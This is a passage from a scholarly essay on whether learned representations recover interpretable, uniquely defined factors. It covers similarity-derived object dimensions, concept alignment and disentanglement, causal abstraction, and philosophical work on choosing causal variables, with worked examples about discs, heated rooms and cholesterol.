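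Researchers disagree about how well Garner's tasks measure all this. Burns points out in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference* that models in which the dimensions do not interact can produce the same speeding up and slowing down. When Burns let a second irrelevant dimension vary, the expected interference did not appear, and performance often improved. In *What Causes Garner Interference?*, the interference shrank as the pause between stimuli grew, which suggests that part of it carries over from the previous trial. It would be risky to assume that integrality is a fixed property of two dimensions, whatever the task.

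### Dimensions from odd-one-out judgements

Garner's tasks require the experimenter to choose the dimensions beforehand. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) instead extracted the dimensions from people's choices. They used photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. On each trial, a participant saw three of them without captions and picked the odd one out.

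*How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) notes that participants did not have to put any property into words. The 1.46 million answers came from over 5,000 people online and covered about 0.14% of the more than one billion possible triplets.

The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, gives the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. If the other objects are a lipstick and a rock, people could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

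The method gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, one for each dimension. The similarity of two objects, xᵢ·xⱼ, is the sum of the products of their numbers. The probability that people keep i and j together and reject k is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

For example, suppose the objects are a koala, a doormat and a pretzel, and the only dimension is fluffiness, with values 1, 1 and 0. The model predicts that 58% of people will reject the pretzel and 21% will reject each of the others. In practice, people choose for many reasons. MPI CBS's *From fluffy to valuable* (2020), which uses the same three objects, mentions that some would reject the koala because it is alive.

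During fitting, a penalty on the sum of the numbers pushes most of them towards zero. The researchers started with 90 dimensions and discarded those that had shrunk nearly to zero, which left 49. Other participants could label most of these easily and consistently, with words such as "food-related" or "red".

The dimensions also predict behaviour well. In the 2019 paper, the model correctly predicted 63.7% of new choices. Guessing would get a third right, and because people disagree, no model could exceed about 67.3%. For 48 objects, the team collected answers on every possible triplet, and the predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. Hebart and colleagues showed participants example pictures that scored high and low on a dimension, without naming it, and asked them to rate other objects on it. These ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of objects.

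This is good evidence that the dimensions capture distinctions people draw and can name. But the model pools everyone's answers and does not separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency, so it describes an average participant. The instructions participants receive are also likely to matter. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* had different groups judge the same 190 objects by how they look, what they are for or where one would find them, and built a separate model from each group's answers. The choice of photographs is another limit. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that the original model used only one picture per object, so its values for "apple" might come from a red apple and fit a green one badly.

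Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025), in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, applied the approach to 600 close-up photographs of 200 materials, such as brass, fleece and oil. Participants chose which of two materials was more similar to a third. From 1.87 million answers, the researchers extracted 36 dimensions, including "viscous" and "metal". Some, such as texture and colour, matched dimensions that earlier experimenters chose by hand, while others, such as "spongy" and "hot", had not appeared in earlier research.

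### Are the human dimensions unique?

Hebart's model has the same ambiguity as Gaussian factors. Rotating all the object vectors together doesn't change any product xᵢ·xⱼ, so it doesn't change any predicted choice. Requiring the vectors' entries to be non-negative and penalizing their sum fixes the axes.

Suppose people judge objects on two dimensions, and two objects score (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their similarity is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. Rotating the dimensions by about 27 degrees changes the scores to (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34). The similarity is still 4 and no score is negative, but the sum of the scores falls from 6 to 5.37. Given only these two objects, the method would select the rotated dimensions over the ones people used.

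More objects rule out more rotations. If each dimension had at least one object that scored on that dimension alone, any rotation other than a reordering would make some number negative. Moran and Aragam describe a similar condition for factor models, in which "anchor" measurements each depend on only one factor. In the 2019 results, every object scored on at least three dimensions, with a median of 14, so this guarantee does not apply, though the dimensions may still be unique.

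The dimensions are fairly stable when a model is refitted. Zheng and colleagues refitted their model 11 times from different random starts and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, 38.75 dimensions in one fit had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a dimension in another, so roughly one in five had no such match. Schmidt and colleagues refitted their model of materials 50 times, and 28 of the 36 dimensions reappeared with correlations above 0.9.

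But all of these fits used the same penalty. PCA also gives the same components every time, and they can still differ from those of ICA. A better test would change the criterion. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a variant that replaces the penalty with a different assumption about how the numbers are distributed and works better with small datasets. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* used this variant, and its five best models had between five and nine dimensions. The study concluded that the meaning of the dimensions was largely preserved, because the models' similarity matrices had an average correlation of 0.92. But rotating the dimensions leaves a similarity matrix unchanged, so this correlation alone cannot show that the dimensions agreed.

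Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, tested a newer method on simulated data with known dimensions. It recovered them accurately when each item belonged to only a few, and less well when the dimensions were diffuse and overlapping. On real datasets, reliability across 30 random starts was above 0.82 in every case. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that different starts can produce distinct solutions that fit about equally well. They also warn that if a model has too many dimensions, the surplus ones may look coherent while reflecting only noise. So being able to label a dimension does not prove that people use it.

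The number of dimensions also depends on the amount of data. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, predictions of people's choices had stopped improving by 1.46 million answers, but the number of dimensions kept rising as the dataset grew. It reached 66 with 4.7 million answers, close to the expected plateau of about 67.5.

The sparsity and non-negativity constraints only select one set of axes from many that predict the same choices, so *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) overstates their role when it presents them as ensuring that the dimensions are interpretable as "the latent structure of human cognition". The labelling and rating experiments do offer some independent support for that interpretation, because people would presumably struggle to label an arbitrary blend of "red" and "food-related".

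## One-to-one recovery and shared meaning

Suppose we grant part of premise 3. A program draws the discs from their position, size and colour, people describe the discs in the same terms, and a learner has recovered the three factors without mixing them. Marconato and colleagues argue that naming the coordinates after these factors can still fail to make them understandable, because a coordinate may depend on size alone and yet change with size in a way that nobody can follow.

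### Turning the knobs

In their picture, a person has a set of knobs, one for each generating factor that the person understands, and a display of the machine's coordinates. Turning a knob is an intervention on that factor. If the person turns the size knob and sees one coordinate respond in an orderly way, the person can call that coordinate "size" too. Concept alignment is the condition under which names carry over like this with their meaning. Formally, each machine coordinate that the person is supposed to understand has the form

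Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ),

where π(j) picks out one factor, Nⱼ is random noise and μⱼ is a function that meets two conditions:

- **D1.** The coordinate depends on one interpretable factor. While that factor stays fixed, the coordinate does not change, even if someone forces all the other factors to new values. Every interpretable factor has at least one such coordinate.
- **D2.** As the factor increases, the coordinate's average over the noise either always rises or always falls.

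Both conditions still hold if we reorder or rescale the factors, or replace a disc's radius with its area. They also hold if a machine stores a factor twice, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a person can trace both values back to the same factor. The definition applies equally well between a person's vocabulary H and the machine's coordinates, and we need that comparison when H differs from the generating factors G.

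### Disentanglement does not fix the order

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement. To measure disentanglement, they fix one factor and note the distribution of one coordinate of the representation. They then force the other factors to whatever values change this distribution most, and average the size of the change over the values of the fixed factor. A representation is disentangled if every coordinate has some factor for which this average is zero.

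If D1 holds, the coordinate's distribution depends only on its own factor, so the result is zero. For the converse, suppose a coordinate depended on both radius and colour. Fixing either one would leave the effect of the other, so the result could not be zero. Each coordinate therefore has only one factor. But a disentangled representation may have no coordinate for some factor, which violates D1, so the equivalence holds only if we also require that every factor has a coordinate.

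None of this implies D2, so alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement. Suppose the discs come in six sizes and the machine encodes them as follows:

| Size of the disc | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's coordinate | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The coordinate depends only on size, so D1 holds. No two sizes share a code, so no information is lost. But a person who knows that sizes 2 and 4 have the codes 1 and 2 would expect size 3 to fall between them, and its code is 6. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, measures the disorder. The squared differences between size and code are 9, 1, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 32, so the correlation is

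1 − (6 × 32)/(6 × 35) ≈ 0.09.

Of the 15 pairs of sizes, the code puts 8 in the right order, about as many as a coin would.

A person with the table could still read every code, so D2 concerns whether people can anticipate a coordinate, not how much information it carries. Conversely, a noisy coordinate can carry little information even when it meets both conditions. If a coordinate is one hundredth of the size plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, its average rises steadily with size, which is enough to meet them, but its correlation with size is only about 0.02, and a single reading is nearly useless.

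To test D2, Marconato and colleagues suggest taking many pairs of settings of one factor and computing the rank correlation between the distance separating the two settings and the distance separating the machine's average responses to them. The shuffled sizes score −0.47, a clear failure. But the code 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 is perfectly monotonic and scores only 0.67, because its last step is longer than the first four together. The score therefore depends on even spacing as well as order. One can instead check whether a linear formula predicts each factor from one coordinate. Success implies that both conditions hold, but they note that this check also misses nonlinear monotonic codes.

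### Lines, levels and circles

Much of identifiability theory concerns continuous factors, and for these D2 often holds automatically, because a continuous, invertible function on an interval must be monotonic. If a coordinate rose and then fell as the radius grew, it would take some value twice, and two radii would share a code. *TRACE* (2026), on causal processes that change over time, defines an invertible function of a single factor as strictly monotonic.

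Marconato and colleagues give an arbitrary shuffling of the continuous line as an extreme case of disentanglement without alignment. Such a shuffling is discontinuous, whereas standard neural networks compute continuous functions. Moran and Aragam's definition of disentanglement, which requires an invertible function for each factor, also gives D2 if those functions are continuous and the factors lie on intervals. Encoders that discard information can still be disentangled without being aligned. For example, an encoder might recover only the square of a disc's distance from the middle, which falls and then rises as the disc crosses the picture.

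Factors with separate levels have no such protection. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) assume that each factor affects only some of the measurements, in a suitable pattern, and leave the mixing function otherwise almost unrestricted. They prove that any remaining re-description can only reorder the factors and relabel the levels within each one. Of the 720 possible labellings of a six-level factor, only the ascending and descending ones satisfy D2, so the shuffled sizes do not.

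An assumption about the direction of effects removes this ambiguity. In one application of Zhang and colleagues' model, the factors are skills that a pupil has or lacks, and the measurements are answers to test questions. Zhang and colleagues assume that a pupil with all the skills a question requires will tend to do better on it than a pupil who lacks one, which lets them recover each level itself. With continuous factors, the data determine the order of the values but not the numbers, so a cutoff for "large" changes whenever someone rescales the coordinate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that discrete factors have the more stable meaning. That seems right for ordered levels when the assumption holds. For unordered categories, such as square, ellipse and heart, D2 does not apply, and a person needs a table in any case.

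Circular factors raise a different problem. Suppose the discs' colours run all the way round the colour wheel, from red back to red. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) explains that a single coordinate can describe any arc of a circle but not the whole circle. The coordinate must either jump somewhere, giving two nearly identical reds distant values, for example, or assign the same value to two different colours.

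Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, observed this in images of an object that varied in hue and size. They trained a standard variational autoencoder and swept the coordinate most closely related to hue. The resulting colours covered only an arc of the colour wheel, and the arc varied with the starting image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best single coordinate carried 0.67 of the information about hue, compared with 0.89 in a model with a circular grid of prototypes, which the researchers had to supply. The autoencoder did better on size, 0.87 against 0.78, and its overall disentanglement scores were similar or higher, so the averages did not reveal its failure on hue.

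*Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) reports a similar benefit for images of rotated digits. Giving the angle its own circular coordinate, anchored to 30 target angles, nearly halved a measure of distance distortion, from 0.625 to 0.325, and slightly reduced the reconstruction error, from 0.121 to 0.115.

A common alternative represents an angle θ by the two numbers cos θ and sin θ. Each depends only on the angle, so D1 holds, but neither meets D2 because each rises and falls as θ increases. Together they give the position of a point on a dial, which most people can read at a glance. D2 is too strict in this case because it applies to each coordinate separately.

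### Concepts that come in blocks

Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases by letting names carry over block by block. Each block of machine coordinates may depend on only one block of the person's concepts, but it may mix the concepts within that block. For instance, a machine may represent an object's position in the picture as an angle and a distance, while the person thinks of it as a horizontal and a vertical position.

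Monotonicity has no obvious meaning for a whole block, so the second condition instead requires that the average map between the two blocks be invertible and that a person be able to simulate it, meaning they can roughly predict how the machine's block will behave. A map that only shifts and rotates the axes meets both requirements. An arbitrary conformal map, which preserves angles locally but can bend a grid into swirls, is invertible but may be too hard to follow. Putting the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky in one block would also confuse people, since a change to the nose might then alter the numbers that represent the sky.

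What a person can simulate depends on their knowledge and mental limits, and Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring it with user studies. For single coordinates, D2 is a mathematical condition that a computer can check, but whether blocks satisfy it is partly a psychological question.

### Concepts that influence one another

So far, each knob has moved only its own factor. But metal glows when it gets hot enough, so turning the temperature knob can also change the colour. Someone who knows this would hesitate to call a coordinate "temperature" if it had no such connection with colour. Block alignment handles this case as long as the person turns knobs in the world, because heating the metal changes both factors, and the machine's coordinates for temperature and colour change with them.

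Even when every coordinate is aligned, a person can wrongly predict the effect of editing the machine's coordinates directly. If the machine's causal model has no link from its temperature coordinate to its colour coordinate, setting temperature to "hot" leaves colour unchanged. Someone who knows that metal changes colour when heated would wrongly expect the colour coordinate to change too.

Ruling this out requires interventions to have matching effects in the two causal models. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, which defines when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a fine one. Intervening in the fine model and then summarising the outcome must give the same result as summarising the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model.

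For example, suppose two heaters with powers a and b warm a room by a + b degrees. A coarse model with only the total power P = a + b is faithful, because settings of (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give P = 3 and warm the room by 3 degrees. If the first heater is twice as effective, the warming is 2a + b, and the same two settings warm the room by 4 and 5 degrees. Setting the total power to 3 then has no single effect, so the coarse model is no longer faithful.

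Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, apply this idea to learned representations. The fine model consists of the learned coordinates, and the coarse model consists of concepts, each computed from one block. They conclude that any invertible change within a block, followed by any compatible reordering of the coordinates, preserves every abstraction of this kind, provided that we update the record of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

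The discs show how mixing causes the damage. If we replace a disc's centre with its left edge, "set the centre to 20" becomes "set the left edge to 20 minus the radius". Because the radius varies, no single value of the left edge works for every disc.

But the theorem permits the shuffled sizes. Setting the size to 3 becomes setting the code to 6, with the same effects on everything else. So a representation can keep its causal meaning even when a person cannot read it without the table.

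Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small experiment with synthetic data. They trained a reference network and ten others, four of which reconstructed the data well enough to use. They set a concept by editing a block in the reference network, then translated the edit to those four. The normalised squared error of the resulting outputs was at most 0.012. They used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts and designed the networks to suit the data, so the experiment does not show how to find the correspondence in an unfamiliar network.

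The complexity of the correspondence must also be limited. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network can always be matched perfectly to a causal model if the maps between them can be arbitrarily complex. The existence of a causal abstraction is then no evidence about the network. This result supports Marconato and colleagues' view that the maps should be ones people can follow, although they argued for it on the grounds of communication.

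### Is alignment sufficient, and is it necessary?

Marconato and colleagues do not claim that aligned concepts guarantee understanding. A person may be inattentive or overwhelmed by an explanation, even if every word in it has the right meaning. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements for understanding a model's predictions. The predictions must depend only on the shared concepts, so turning a picture of an apple upside down should not change the prediction if the concepts stay the same. The model must also combine the concepts in a way its user can reason about, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

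Their version of alignment is also stricter than D2. If a person judges that an apple has become larger, the model's score for size must rise, whereas D2 would accept a score that always fell. The stricter rule suits explanations better, because someone who reads "size: 0.9" in a printed explanation can't tell that the scale is reversed, while someone turning a knob would quickly notice and correct for it. The rule doesn't specify how much the score must rise, since people's units are arbitrary too.

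An earlier definition makes alignment look less necessary. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a function interpretable to a user if translating its output always gives the same answer the user would reach unaided from the translated inputs. A translation is sound if the old and new terms apply to the same objects, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" do. By this standard the shuffled sizes are acceptable, because the table is a sound translation. The paper accepts that any function is interpretable in principle, though not easily understood by every user. D2 is one way to make the translation easy.

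Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why perfect alignment is unnecessary. People communicate well without agreeing exactly on what words mean, and only the concepts that appear in the messages have to match. If a model explains which apples are ripe, its colour coordinate has to work for red but perhaps not for blue.

Alignment reduces the number of labelled examples needed to match a representation to a person's vocabulary. For ℓ yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that an unaligned representation could require up to 2^ℓ examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts. With an aligned one, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because varying each concept once identifies its coordinate. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that uses this advantage to learn which coordinate belongs to each concept and how to convert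 its values. But the method assumes that the person's concepts and the learned coordinates both recover the same causal factors, which is another form of premise 3.

Critics doubt that this assumption fits ordinary concepts. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) argues that measures of disentanglement require known generating factors with one dimension for each, and that neither condition holds for complex human concepts learned from natural data. Block alignment relaxes the one-dimension requirement, and comparing the machine directly with H avoids the need for known factors. However, Marconato and colleagues admit that no existing measure suits blocks or concepts that influence one another.

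*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) criticizes the use of "concept alignment" for several different goals, and finds that achieving one does not reliably achieve the others. For example, it distinguishes matching case by case from matching only in overall distribution. If the six sizes of disc are equally common, the shuffled code has the same distribution as the correct one but is right only for size 5. On real data, methods without paired examples failed to produce a meaningful case-by-case match, but pairing as little as 1% of the data was enough to recover it.

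All these definitions also treat the person's vocabulary as fixed. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes cases where a concept missing from that vocabulary makes the known concepts relate to each other in ways that contradict their expected meaning. Adding the missing concept made the human and machine representations consistent again. In such cases, it may be better for the person to learn a new concept than for the machine to conform to the old ones.

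## Whether natural data have one true set of variables

Premise 2 is that the data have a true set of factors, and that the recovered factors are this set. Its meaning is clear for the disc pictures, because a program with three inputs generated them and we can look those inputs up. Street photographs, gene measurements and ordinary text also have causes, but no program lists them, and we can usually describe the same causes in several ways. Premise 2 is true only if one of those descriptions is the right one.

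In nonlinear ICA, observations alone do not determine the factors. But even if we knew everything about a system, including how it would respond to any action, we could still ask whether we had reason to prefer one set of variables.

### Two vocabularies for one system

Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, starts with two particles on a line. Their positions P₁ and P₂ are independent, each with variance 1, and neither affects the other. Spirtes then describes the same pair by two other variables:

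C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂.

Anyone who knows C and D can work out the positions, and vice versa, so one can say the same things in either vocabulary.

In the new vocabulary, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but neither affects the other and nothing else affects both. If we change C and leave D alone, D stays where it was. The positions are not a common cause of C and D, because C and D are the same positions at the same moment, described differently. Causal inference normally treats a correlation as a sign of a direct effect or a common cause. Spirtes concludes that re-description is another way for two variables to be correlated.

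How many variables an action changes also depends on the vocabulary. If the particles are at 2 and 3, moving the first one to 0 changes only one position, but it changes both C (from 7 to 3) and D (from 8 to 6). Conversely, changing C while keeping D fixed moves both particles.

This symmetry recalls a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and has been observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined afterwards. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is more artificial than "green", because whether a definition needs the date depends on which words we start with. If "bleen" describes things that are blue and observed before the date, or green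 and not, then a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen".

"All emeralds are green" conflicts with "all emeralds are grue", but a full description of the particles in one of Spirtes's vocabularies never conflicts with its translation into the other. The two vocabularies lead to different conclusions only when someone applies a rule to each separately, such as "prefer the description with fewer causal arrows" or "change one variable at a time".

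### How one arrow becomes a loop

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term for everything the model leaves out.

Consider two rooms whose temperatures, in degrees above the temperature outdoors, are x₁ and x₂. Each room has its own heater. A fan blows air from the first room into the second, which gains half a degree for every degree in the first:

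x₁ = e₁
x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e₂

The error terms e₁ and e₂ are the heaters' contributions, which vary independently and with equal variance. Now describe the same rooms by the total and the difference of their temperatures:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

To translate the equations, we write the new variables in terms of the old ones, apply the old equations, and translate the result back. Since x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2, this gives

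y₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/4 + (e₁ + e₂)
y₂ = −(y₁ + y₂)/4 + (e₁ − e₂).

The values on the right are those of a moment earlier, because the air takes time to move. Once the temperatures have settled, the earlier and later values are equal, and we can collect terms:

y₁ = y₂/3 + e′, where e′ = (4/3)(e₁ + e₂)
y₂ = −y₁/5 + e″, where e″ = (4/5)(e₁ − e₂).

The single arrow from x₁ to x₂ has become a feedback loop, in which the total and the difference affect each other. As a check, suppose the heaters contribute 2 degrees and 1 degree. Both rooms then settle at 2 degrees, so the total is 4 and the difference is 0. The new equations give the same values, with 0/3 + (4/3)·3 = 4 for the total and −4/5 + (4/5)·1 = 0 for the difference.

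If the heaters' contributions are Gaussian, as the edges of the discs were, then e′ and e″ are independent, because the contributions have equal variance. The loop is then an ordinary linear model with feedback, and no one could tell from its form that we made it from a simpler one. If the contributions are not Gaussian, a rule that errors must be independent would exclude the total and the difference. Eberhardt calls the indistinguishability of such models "quite general".

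### Does simplicity select the temperatures?

One arrow is simpler than a loop, so a preference for simple causal graphs favours the temperatures over the total and the difference. Spirtes shows that this preference has practical value, because a simple graph tends to acquire extra arrows, loops and correlated errors when it is expressed in the "wrong" variables, and the algorithms that can recover such graphs from data are slower and less informative. In 2007 Spirtes knew of no provably reliable algorithm for graphs with both loops and correlated errors. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues, 2013) later presented a method that allows for both loops and hidden common causes.

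However, the heaters' contributions, e₁ = x₁ and e₂ = x₂ − 0.5x₁, are also a re-description of the rooms, and they give a graph with fewer arrows than the temperatures do, because there is no arrow between them. Every linear model of this kind has a re-description without arrows, made of its own error terms. If we strictly preferred the graph with the fewest arrows, we would therefore always lose the causal relations that the model was meant to describe.

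Choosing the simplest model can also mislead someone who starts with the total and the difference. These two variables have a correlation of only −0.12, and a model with one arrow from y₁ to y₂ and a coefficient of −1/13 reproduces their variances and covariance exactly. This model is simpler than the loop and fits equally well on ordinary days. But the coefficient in the translated system is −1/5, and the one-arrow model gives wrong predictions when someone changes the heating.

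### Does the ability to intervene select them?

If each room has a heater, we can change e₁ without changing e₂. In the other description, the same action changes both e′ and e″, which seems to give us a reason to prefer the temperatures as variables.

Suppose instead that the building has one boiler and a valve. Turning up the boiler adds the same amount of heat to both rooms, and turning the valve moves heat from one room to the other. The boiler then changes e₁ + e₂, which appears in the equation for the total, but not e₁ − e₂, which appears in the equation for the difference. With this equipment, one can act on the total and the difference separately, but heating only the first room requires adjusting both the boiler and the valve.

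If the boiler adds 1 degree to each of the earlier contributions, the rooms settle at 3 and 3.5 degrees. The total rises from 4 to 6.5, and the difference falls from 0 to −0.5, which is exactly −1/5 of the change in the total. The one-arrow model predicts a fall of only 0.19.

Eberhardt also considers whether a system's behaviour over time could identify its variables. A linear system settles if the eigenvalues of its matrix of effects, which govern whether disturbances grow or fade, are all smaller than 1 in absolute value. Translation leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the translated system settles whenever the original does. Eberhardt argues that even if both systems also settled after every intervention, this would not identify the variables. Eberhardt treats interventions and simplicity as possible aids to choosing variables, and takes Spirtes's result to suggest that no set is "correct".

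A defender of the temperatures could object that the boiler changes the total only by sending hot water to two places, so it performs two actions. Spirtes considers a similar objection about the particles. Changing C without changing D would mean moving two separate particles at the same instant by coordinated amounts, and no reliable mechanism could do this without a signal faster than light. Spirtes accepts that this might make the positions the right variables in that example, but gives two reasons why it does little to identify the right variables in other cases. First, predictions about the effect of a change hold even if the change happens by accident, and real actions, such as passing a law or prescribing a drug, are so complex that we seldom know in advance which variable they change. Second, many variables in biology, psychology and economics have no separate locations. Inflation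 and gross domestic product, for example, are properties of the same economy.

The second reason seems stronger for machine learning. The factors behind a face, a sentence or a cell's gene activity are rarely in different places, so we cannot use location to tell which of them are real.

### Raising total cholesterol

So far, each description has contained all the information in the other. More often, a variable that people measure summarises several others and loses some of the information. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) use the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. They invented these probabilities:

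| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a treatment raises people's total cholesterol from low to medium. Their risk rises from 0.4 to 0.8 if the treatment raises LDL, but falls to 0.1 if it raises HDL. Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation ambiguous because the instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" doesn't specify which to raise.

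Observing the population does not help. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. Among people with medium total cholesterol, about 73% therefore have the harmful combination, and the group's overall risk is 0.61. A researcher might take this as the effect of medium cholesterol, but neither way of giving a person medium cholesterol produces that risk. A randomised trial does not help either. It would give a clear answer for one drug, but no indication that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart.

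Adding a second variable removes the ambiguity, but the answer then depends on which variable we add. If we describe people by total cholesterol and HDL, raising the total while holding HDL fixed means raising LDL, and the risk goes up. If we describe them by total cholesterol and LDL, raising the total while holding LDL fixed means raising HDL, and the risk goes down. Spirtes constructs a case with two yes-or-no variables in which the two ways of completing the description are symmetrical, so neither is more natural.

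Whether a manipulation is ambiguous also depends on the effect of interest. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for low, medium and high total cholesterol, regardless of what makes up the total, so raising the total has a determinate effect on heart disease. But Spirtes and Scheines also include a "disease 1" that only HDL causes, and total cholesterol has an indeterminate effect on that disease.

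Doctors have long measured total cholesterol and discussed it with patients, so it is a human concept. But in the first version of the example, it is a poor variable for predicting how a treatment affects the heart. A learner that separated LDL from HDL would predict this effect better, though its variables would match the older vocabulary less well.

### Criteria for choosing variables

Much of this debate takes place within interventionism, an account of causation developed by James Woodward, among others. Roughly, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that Woodward's 2003 version places no effective constraints on which variables to use. As a result, it either fails to favor high-level explanations, such as those of psychology, over low-level ones, or favors explanations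 that are too abstract.

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them. Good variables:

- are well-defined targets for interventions;
- have unambiguous effects when someone intervenes on them;
- can take any of their values, whatever values the others have;
- allow a description with few causal relations;
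- take part in relations that remain stable when background conditions change.

Total cholesterol fails the second criterion with respect to heart disease, and it fails the third if HDL and LDL are also in the model, because they determine its value. Both descriptions of the rooms meet the third criterion, since any total can occur with any difference. How they do on the first depends on whether the building has two heaters or a boiler and a valve. The criteria can also conflict. Using the heaters' contributions as the variables requires the fewest arrows, but someone who cares about how the fan carries heat between the rooms would want to keep the arrow.

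Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, examines the first two criteria more closely. Dong starts from Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y. Such an intervention cuts X off from its other causes, affects Y only through X, and is independent of anything else that causes Y. It need only be conceivable. For example, Newton's theory tells us how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away, although nobody can move it. An intervention is then well-defined for a particular study if two conditions hold:

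1. The effect of X on Y is sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions.
2. The researchers can reliably work out this effect from the intervention they actually have, directly or indirectly.

In the cholesterol example, condition 1 fails for heart disease, so the researchers have to replace the variable, and a better experiment would not help. If only condition 2 fails, the variable may be fine and the researchers need a better intervention or better data. Other writers have required only that every way of setting X to a value lead to the same outcome. Dong objects that inconsistent results can come from a failure of either condition, and that only an indeterminate effect counts against the variable.

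Dong also describes a failure that arises when people disagree about what a concept covers, because an intervention on it can then mean different things. Dong's example is race, which some people regard as biological, some as a social construction and some as both. Changing a person's genes and changing how others treat that person are different interventions, and Dong doubts that researchers will agree on which would count as changing someone's race. For premise 3, this means some human concepts may be too contested to correspond to any one causal variable.

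Dong sees the choice of variables as highly pragmatic. A coarse variable may be worth using, despite some ambiguity, because it is easy to measure and applies to many situations. For instance, more biodiverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two habitats with equal biodiversity can differ in how their species interact, and therefore in stability. Researchers can still use biodiversity as a cause if they compare habitats with similar interactions.

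Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that a badly chosen variable can also lead to wrong conclusions about causes. Suppose HDL causes disease 1, LDL causes disease 2, and researchers record only the two diseases and total cholesterol. The diseases are independent in the population, but not among people with the same total. If someone with high total cholesterol does not have disease 1, the explanation is less likely to be high HDL and more likely to be high LDL, so disease 2 is more likely. This pattern usually indicates that two variables both cause a third, so a standard algorithm would conclude that both diseases cause cholesterol, which reverses the true direction.

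Casini and colleagues call a variable ill-defined only relative to a set of variables. Suppose dairy foods raise LDL but not HDL. Total cholesterol is well-defined in a set with only dairy consumption, but becomes ill-defined if the set also includes heart disease. Roughly, the test is whether knowing the total makes the separate influences on it irrelevant for predicting the other variable. Total cholesterol fails this test for heart disease because it still matters whether a high total comes from LDL or HDL.

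They also propose a way to detect some ill-defined variables with ICA. An ordinary variable has its own independent source of variation, whereas total cholesterol varies only because HDL and LDL vary. In the example with two diseases, if the sources are not Gaussian, ICA could reveal that total cholesterol shares one source with each disease and has none of its own. This would show that it combines at least two things. The test is delicate because errors in measuring total cholesterol would look like an independent source. But in this case the results of identifiability theory don't have to match a human concept and can be used to correct it.

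### Three readings of an identifiability theorem

With natural data, nobody can check the recovered factors against the true ones. There are at least three ways to understand what an identifiability theorem establishes in that case.

On a realist reading, the world has a privileged description, and a learner that meets the assumptions recovers it up to order and scale. Joshi and colleagues call this view Platonic and say it is a common but often unstated premise of causal representation learning. This view requires premise 2 in full.

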